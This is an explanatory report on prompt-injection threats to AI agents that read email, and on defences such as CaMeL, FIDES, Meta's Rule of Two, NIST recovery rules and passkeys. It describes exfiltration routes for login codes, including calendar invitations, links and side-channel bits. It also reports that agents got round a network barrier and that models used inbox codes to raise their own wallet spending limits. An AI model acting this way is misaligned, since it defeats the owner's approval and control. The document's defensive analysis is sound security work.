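False information can do harm even when it contains no instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks with planted data succeeded 49.1 percent of the time against an unprotected agent and 23.1 percent of the time against CaMeL with its policies enabled. An email can also make the quarantined model write a misleading summary. The summary can't trigger a tool, but Ruth may act on it.

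Secrets can leak through an agent's behaviour as well as through the text it sends. If a program takes a visible step only when a secret has a certain value, an observer learns something about the secret. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter tracked such leaks incompletely, and that its retries after a refusal could reveal a secret one bit at a time. A six-digit login code contains only about 20 bits. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave these indirect leaks out of FIDES, because blocking them all would forbid too much. Exploiting them is harder than directly asking the agent to send the code, and no source here reports anyone doing so against a real user.

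As tested, FIDES checked only tool calls and treated answers to the user as harmless, so it wouldn't have stopped leaks through a link or an image in an answer, like those in Shortwave and Copilot. Costa and colleagues note that developers can apply the policy to answers too, and developers of a mail agent would need to do so.

Others have tried to make the plans easier to check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python has too many features for strong guarantees and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) keep Python but examine every path through the plan before any tool runs. Their software can reject a plan in which untrusted text determines who receives money, show the model the offending path and prompt it for a corrected one. It approximates loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

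### Simpler rules for developers

Developers can get part of this protection without labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper discussed by Willison (2025), describes patterns that protect an agent by preventing it from doing arbitrary tasks. One is the two-model split. In another, the agent commits to a list of steps before it reads anything. In a third, the model chooses from a fixed set of actions.

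For Ruth's inbox, a developer could give each email to a separate model that returns only a category and an urgency from one to five. Conventional code would then sort the mail. A hostile email could cause the model to mark it urgent, but it couldn't affect how the agent treats the bank's message. Ruth would get a sorted inbox but no written summary.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

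- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but the third property also covers harmful changes that send nothing out, such as deleting mail.

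Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot, which has all three properties because it reads an inbox and sends replies. The developer could remove A by showing the bot only mail from trustworthy senders, or remove B by running it without access to real private data. The developer could also restrict C by letting the bot write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. Only restricting C leaves Ruth with an agent that reads all her mail.

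The rule also applies to web access. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the agent could open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones it put together itself. That restriction would have stopped the automatic leak in Shortwave.

Meta acknowledges that users may approve things blindly and that the rule doesn't prevent misleading answers or excessive permissions. It also says that some popular uses fit the rule poorly, such as background work where asking a person is disruptive. An agent that answers mail overnight is one example. The support assistant that Meta later used for Instagram recovery seems to have had all three properties and no human supervision.

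### Relying on the model or on the software around it

The main alternative is to train the model to resist injected instructions, or to put a detector in front of it. Both are easy to add to an existing agent and don't require a policy for every tool. They might also catch problems that labels can't, since noticing a suspicious invoice requires interpreting its text.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan AI and several universities, argues that these measures are useful but can't be the only barrier. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a program, and having separate software check every action against an explicit policy. All eleven real attacks on agents that the paper examines involved data flowing somewhere it shouldn't have.

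The case against trained resistance and detectors rests largely on adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that such attackers have repeatedly got past both without much extra effort, and conjectures that persistent attackers always will. The recent browser tests in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded are some evidence of how far training and added safeguards can go. But a low failure rate in tests can change when someone invents a new kind of attack, whereas the rule that blocked sending Ruth's code doesn't depend on how the stranger words his email.

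*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares the approaches. On the existing benchmark cases it selected, no attack succeeded against any set-up, because the underlying model was recent. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time both without a defence and against SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. The rate was 7.5 percent against PromptArmor, a detector, and 2.5 percent against CaMeL. But agents finished only 27.5 percent of their tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90 percent with PromptArmor.

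All these rates are multiples of 2.5 percent, which would fit a set of 40 cases. If there were 40, CaMeL let one attack through and PromptArmor three, which is too small a difference to rank them on security. The difference in finished tasks is much clearer and explains why a company might prefer PromptArmor. The comparison doesn't show how PromptArmor would do against an attacker who had studied it.

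A developer can combine the two by running a detector on incoming mail and applying a strict rule to what leaves. For login codes, the strict rule rarely gets in Ruth's way, since she almost never wants one to go anywhere except the service that issued it. Applying the same rule to all her mail would interfere far more, as her reply to Tom showed. Somebody still has to translate what she wants into a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an unsolved problem and argues against simply leaving it to another model, because nobody could then prove that the policy matched her intentions.

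The paper also considers the objection that a capable enough agent will find a way around any such software. In the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents couldn't connect directly to the internet, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages and got it to make outside requests for them. The paper attributes this to an incomplete barrier and doesn't conclude that barriers are futile. A mail agent may have similar indirect routes. If it can't send email but can create calendar events, the calendar may email every guest an invitation with the login code in the event's title.

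## Confirmation and recovery steps that an inbox reader cannot complete

Most of the controls described so far run in the agent's software, or between the agent and the mailbox, and try to keep a login code from reaching the wrong person. The services that send the codes can also change their procedures so that the text of an email is no longer enough to get into an account. A code leaked through a calendar invitation would then be much less useful to the stranger.

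### What an emailed code proves

Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, offers wallets that an AI agent can spend from. The owner logs in with an email address and a one-time code sent to it, and the session lasts 28 days. The owner can also set spending limits, and an example in the documentation caps payments at 100 USDC each, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. When someone tries to set these limits, or a list of permitted recipients, Circle emails a second code to the login address to confirm the change.

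A person is supposed to use this second code to approve what the agent may spend. This works if only Ruth can read the inbox, because her agent can request a higher limit but nothing changes until she enters the code. If she has also connected the agent to her mail, the agent can read the code too. The service can check that the code is correct, but not whether Ruth or the agent entered it. The login code goes to the same inbox, so requiring both codes adds no protection against anyone who can read that inbox.

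Bayes' rule makes the loss exact. Let A mean that Ruth approved the change and C that the correct code came back. Then

P(A | C) / P(not A | C) = [P(C | A) / P(C | not A)] × [P(A) / P(not A)].

The first fraction on the right measures how strongly a returned code supports the conclusion that she approved. To use invented numbers, suppose she enters the code 95 percent of the time when she wants a change, and somebody else returns it in one case in 1,000 when she doesn't want one. The fraction is then 950. If an agent with inbox access returned half of the codes for changes she hadn't approved, the fraction would fall to 1.9. A longer code wouldn't help, because the agent reads the code instead of guessing it.

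*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested with inbox access used such codes to raise their own spending limits.

In May 2026, Circle's documentation told users, in neutral terms, that an agent with access to their inbox could log in for them and perform every wallet operation. By late October, Circle was warning users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, because anyone who can read the inbox can log in to the wallet and change its spending policies. It advised them to enter the login code themselves. Over the same months, sessions grew from 7 days to 28, so users need fewer login codes, but anyone who gets in has more time.

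Even a user who keeps the agent out of her inbox may end up giving it the code. Circle's *Skill*, a set of instructions for agents, had the agent ask the user for the code and enter it for her. This involves a person, but the service can't confirm that, and users get used to handing over codes when an agent asks. Another version, Circle's *agent-wallet-policy*, has the user run the command in her own terminal. That is a better habit, but the service still receives only a returned code. Anthony Anzalone, quoted in Coin-Turk's *Yale ve Cornell, AI ajanların cüzdan limitlerini izinsiz artırdığını buldu*, said that most agent payment systems verify that an approval arrived but can't guarantee that a person gave it.

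### NIST's rules on email

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) treat email differently for authentication, when someone logs in, and recovery, when someone has lost the means to log in. NIST writes the guidelines for US government services, so Ruth's shop doesn't have to follow them.

NIST's guidelines prohibit sending login codes by email for three reasons: a password alone may open the mailbox, someone may intercept the message in transit, and an attack on the domain name system may reroute it. An agent that the owner has allowed into the mailbox adds a reason beyond NIST's three, because it can read the code without the mail password. Neither an emailed login code, like the one for the agent wallet, nor a magic link would meet this standard.

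NIST allows services to send account recovery codes or links by email. These can stay valid for up to 24 hours, while a code sent by text message must expire within 10 minutes. The longer period helps people who rarely check their mail. It also makes timing much less of a problem for a stranger, because an agent that summarizes Ruth's mail once a day would normally read the code before it expired.

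How much an emailed code can do depends on the account's assurance level, NIST's measure of how strong its login is. At the lowest level, where a password is enough to log in, one emailed code can be enough to recover the account. The second level requires two factors for login, and a person recovering such an account must supply one of the following:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods;
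- one recovery code and an authenticator, such as a security key, that is still registered to the account;
- fresh proof of identity, if the service has checked the owner's identity before.

Ruth can obtain a recovery code in three ways. She may have saved one on paper when she registered, the service may issue one to an address on file, or it may send one to a recovery contact, someone she trusts to pass it on. An emailed code and a texted code count as one method, since the service issues both to addresses on file. But if the service has registered Ruth's phone as an authenticator, which NIST permits with restrictions, a texted code can serve as the second item. Someone who reads both her email and her texts could then recover the account.

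NIST doesn't count replacing a forgotten password as account recovery if the user can still log in another way. The user has to log in that way before setting a new password, and an emailed link isn't a substitute.

### What each alternative changes

When someone requests an ordinary password reset, the service emails a secret, and whoever returns the secret chooses a new password. The table covers two threats to that procedure. In the first, a remote attacker requests the reset on his own computer and gets the email's text through Ruth's agent. In the second, a browser agent follows the attacker's instructions in a browser where Ruth is logged in to her mail.

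| Measure | What changes in the reset | Stops the remote attacker? | Stops the browser agent? | Cost if the user loses a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, with no emailed alternative | A signature from the user's device replaces the emailed secret | Yes | Yes, if each use requires the user to act; not in accounts already open | She needs a synced copy or a second passkey |
| Confirmation on a separate device | The user approves the exact change before it takes effect | Yes, unless she approves his request | Yes, unless she approves its request | She needs another registered device |
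| Link that works only in the requesting browser | The service checks which browser returns the secret | No, if he requested the reset | No | Little; she can start again elsewhere |
| Waiting period with notices elsewhere | The new password takes effect later | Only if she objects in time | Only if she objects in time | She waits, and may miss notices sent to the lost device |
| Recovery that needs more than email | The service asks for a second item | Yes, unless he has that item | Yes, unless the agent can get that item | She may lose the account if the item was on the device |

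### Passkeys

Ruth can log in to her shop with a passkey without using her mailbox. When she registers the passkey, her device creates two related cryptographic keys and gives the shop the public one. At login, the shop sends her device a random number. She unlocks the passkey, her device signs the number with the private key, and the shop checks the signature.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classifies WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, as resistant to phishing because it ties the key to the site's domain name. A fake site can't collect a signature that works on the real one. A code that people type isn't tied to one session, so whoever obtains it can pass it on.

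Adding a passkey achieves little if the shop keeps its emailed reset, because anyone who can read the inbox can use the reset instead. The shop has to remove the emailed reset or require an additional check for it. Circle already offers passkeys for a different kind of wallet, according to its documentation.

The check on the domain name doesn't restrain a browser agent, because the agent is on the real site. Ruth is protected there by having to do something physical, such as touch a button on a security key. NIST calls this authentication intent, and it is meant to make it harder for software on her computer, such as malware, to use her credentials without her knowledge. A face scan doesn't always establish intent, since a camera may capture her face while she is doing something else. In those cases, NIST requires an explicit action such as a tap.

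After Ruth has logged in, the agent can use the open session. The shop can ask for the passkey again before it changes a recovery address, but the prompt normally shows the site's name but not the action. If she is shopping there at the time, she may assume the prompt is for her purchase.

A user who loses their phone can restore a synced passkey after regaining access to the account that stores it, but regaining access may depend on email. A key that never leaves its hardware is lost with the device. NIST considers such keys more secure and requires them at its highest assurance level. To reduce the need for recovery, NIST also recommends that services encourage users to keep at least two separate ways to log in.

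### Confirmation on a separate device

A separate device can show Ruth what she is approving. Suppose her agent asks to raise its daily limit from 500 to 5,000 USDC. The wallet company sends that exact request to an app on her phone. She reads and approves it, the phone signs the text, and the company makes only the signed change. An agent confined to her laptop can ask for the increase but can't approve it. The protection fails if the confirmation opens in a browser tab that the agent controls, or if the agent can also operate her phone.

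Circle's *Building Secure AI Tools for Blockchain* (2025) had already argued that users need a way to verify that an agent executes the transaction they requested, and that prompting the model to double-check is a naive way to do this. The company's researchers released an extension that automates approval requests in agents built with an OpenAI toolkit. The extension could catch an accidental error, such as a payment on the wrong blockchain, but it gives less protection if a hijacked agent can bypass its own software.

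Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, keeps the limits on its trading agents outside the agents' software. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026), customers can cap each trade and the total over 24 hours, and set a loss at which the agent stops until they turn trading back on in the app. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* reports that the limits run on Coinbase's servers, and that customers change them through an account protected by a password and two-factor authentication. Coinbase says this prevents an agent from changing its own permissions. That is plausible for an agent that has only the trading connection. But an agent in a browser where Ruth is already logged in to Coinbase might be able to change the limits on the settings page, unless Coinbase asks for the second factor again before each change.

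### Links that work only in one browser

A service can also tie a reset link to the browser that requested it. The service stores a random value in a cookie in that browser and accepts the link only if the browser also sends the cookie. If Ruth requests a reset and her agent leaks the link to a stranger, he can't use it on his own computer.

But the stranger usually requests the reset himself, so the cookie is in his browser and the leaked link works there. Zenity's takeover of a Claude.ai account followed this order, so binding the link to the requesting browser wouldn't have stopped it. A browser agent also gets past this check by requesting the reset and opening the link in the same browser.

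A stricter version would allow resets only from browsers Ruth has logged in from before. That would stop the remote attacker but still not the browser agent. It would also lock Ruth out if she lost her only computer, whereas the simpler version would only require her to start again on another one. Both versions inconvenience people who request a reset on a laptop and open their mail on a phone.

### Delays and notices

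A waiting period delays the effect of a reset so that Ruth has time to object. But she has to find out about the reset first, and an alert sent to the same inbox may never reach her. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses per account and to notify all of them of a recovery, except, in most cases, postal addresses. If the only non-postal address is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter.

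NIST mentions that recovery may involve long waits but doesn't set a general waiting period. Without a wait, the letter would arrive after the stranger had changed the password. Suppose Ruth has a 30 percent chance of missing the notice on any given day, independent of other days. She would then have a 30 percent chance of missing it throughout a one-day wait, and a 2.7 percent chance (0.3³) throughout a three-day wait. The days would not be independent if she were away on a two-week holiday. Ruth would also have to wait three days whenever she really had lost her phone.

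The service also has to decide who may cancel a reset. If anyone can cancel by clicking a link in the notice, a stranger with access to Ruth's inbox could keep cancelling her real attempts to recover the account. If she has to log in to cancel, she may be unable to stop a stranger's reset. Easy cancellation seems the better choice, because a delay usually does less damage than a takeover. NIST similarly reasons that leaving a possibly compromised credential active is usually worse than disabling one by mistake.

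### Recovery that needs more than email

NIST's rule about two different methods has an effect similar to the second factor on Ruth's carrier account, and it needn't lock out everyone who loses a device. If Ruth has a saved code, a recovery email address and a recovery contact, she can restore the account with any two of them, so she can lose one and still get back in. A stranger who reads her email would still need a second method. If Ruth has set up only two methods and loses either, she will need a remaining authenticator or an identity check.

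The saved code has to be kept where the agent can't access it. NIST intends people to keep it offline, for instance on paper. If Ruth photographs it and emails the picture to herself, her mail agent may have access to both items the service requires.

IDPro, an association for people who work on digital identity, gives Reddit as an example of strict recovery. A user who has lost the password, the backup codes and every device used for two-factor authentication loses the account for good. That may be tolerable for a discussion site but not for a pension. In the same article, IDPro says that different recovery designs may all be right, depending on the threats a service faces. People also lose access to their email addresses, as IDPro points out, so an alternative to email helps some honest users too.

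### Approval fatigue

Any measure that relies on Ruth's approval is weaker if she approves without looking. NIST reports that attackers have exploited this by sending a person many login requests until the person approves one to make them stop. It therefore no longer accepts a method in which the phone shows a number and the user presses a button to confirm that it matches the one on the computer. People can press the button without comparing the two. A list of numbers to choose from isn't enough either, because the user can guess.

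Instead, a person must carry a secret from one device to the other by typing or scanning a code. NIST also recommends limiting how many push notifications a service sends between successful logins. A phone that shows the exact action could meet the stricter rule if Ruth also had to type in a short code from her computer. If the stranger started the request on his own computer, the code would be on his screen, not hers. He might still get her agent to display the code and ask her to enter it, and she would then have to notice that she didn't want the action shown on her phone.

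NIST's account shows that such attacks happen but gives no rate. It also concerns logins, and people may respond differently to requests from an agent they chose to install. The MiniScope simulation measured interruptions, not mistaken approvals. So the evidence supports having few confirmations but doesn't establish how many are too many. Reserving them for rare changes with large consequences, such as a new recovery address, makes sense. The agent wallet's rules do this fairly well, since changing a spending limit requires a code and an ordinary payment within the limit doesn't. Their weakness is that the code goes to an inbox the agent may be able to read.

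### Who should bear the burden

Circle's warning leaves most of the protection to users. Coin-Turk found no concrete product change in the company's statements beyond the warning. According to 24-ore's *Agjentët e inteligjencës artificiale i rritën vetë limitet e shpenzimeve kripto*, which relays a CoinDesk report, Circle responded to the researchers' findings by pointing to its instructions. The researchers replied that this shifts the burden to users and is unlikely to work, partly because an agent without email access may find saved credentials elsewhere. Coinbase enforces its limits itself, but The Paypers notes that the company still makes customers responsible for the risk of their agents' transactions.

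Ruth should arguably keep some responsibility, since she chose to connect the agent and benefits from it. But she would find the warning hard to follow, because the available mail permissions don't let her exclude login codes. Her best option is probably to register the wallet, the bank and the mobile carrier with a second email address that no agent can read. This works without anyone else's cooperation, as long as she doesn't forward that mail to her main inbox. However, she then has another mailbox to protect and has to remember which accounts matter.

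Makers of agents can withhold security mail from the model, though any filter makes errors. They can also block the agent from entering a code unless the user has asked for that login. They are well placed to do this because they know what their software can read. But each maker protects only its own customers, and a service that receives a code has no way to check whether the agent that read it had such a rule.

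The services that send codes can do the most to protect accounts. When a shop changes its reset procedure, the change protects every customer, whichever agent they use, and the shop knows which actions would do serious harm. But the shop also has to handle calls from people who have lost their phones, and it loses customers who give up, while much of the benefit goes to users who would otherwise have lost accounts. That may explain why many services still allow resets by email.

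For codes sent by text message or phone call, NIST places duties on the service because users may have a limited understanding of the risks and little ability to control them. The service must offer an alternative, explain the risks, include them in its risk assessment and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable. The same reasoning applies to emailed recovery codes now that agents read mail. It is also a reason to make the safer procedure the default, since Ruth is unlikely to change the settings on an old carrier account if she has forgotten that it could give access to her other accounts.
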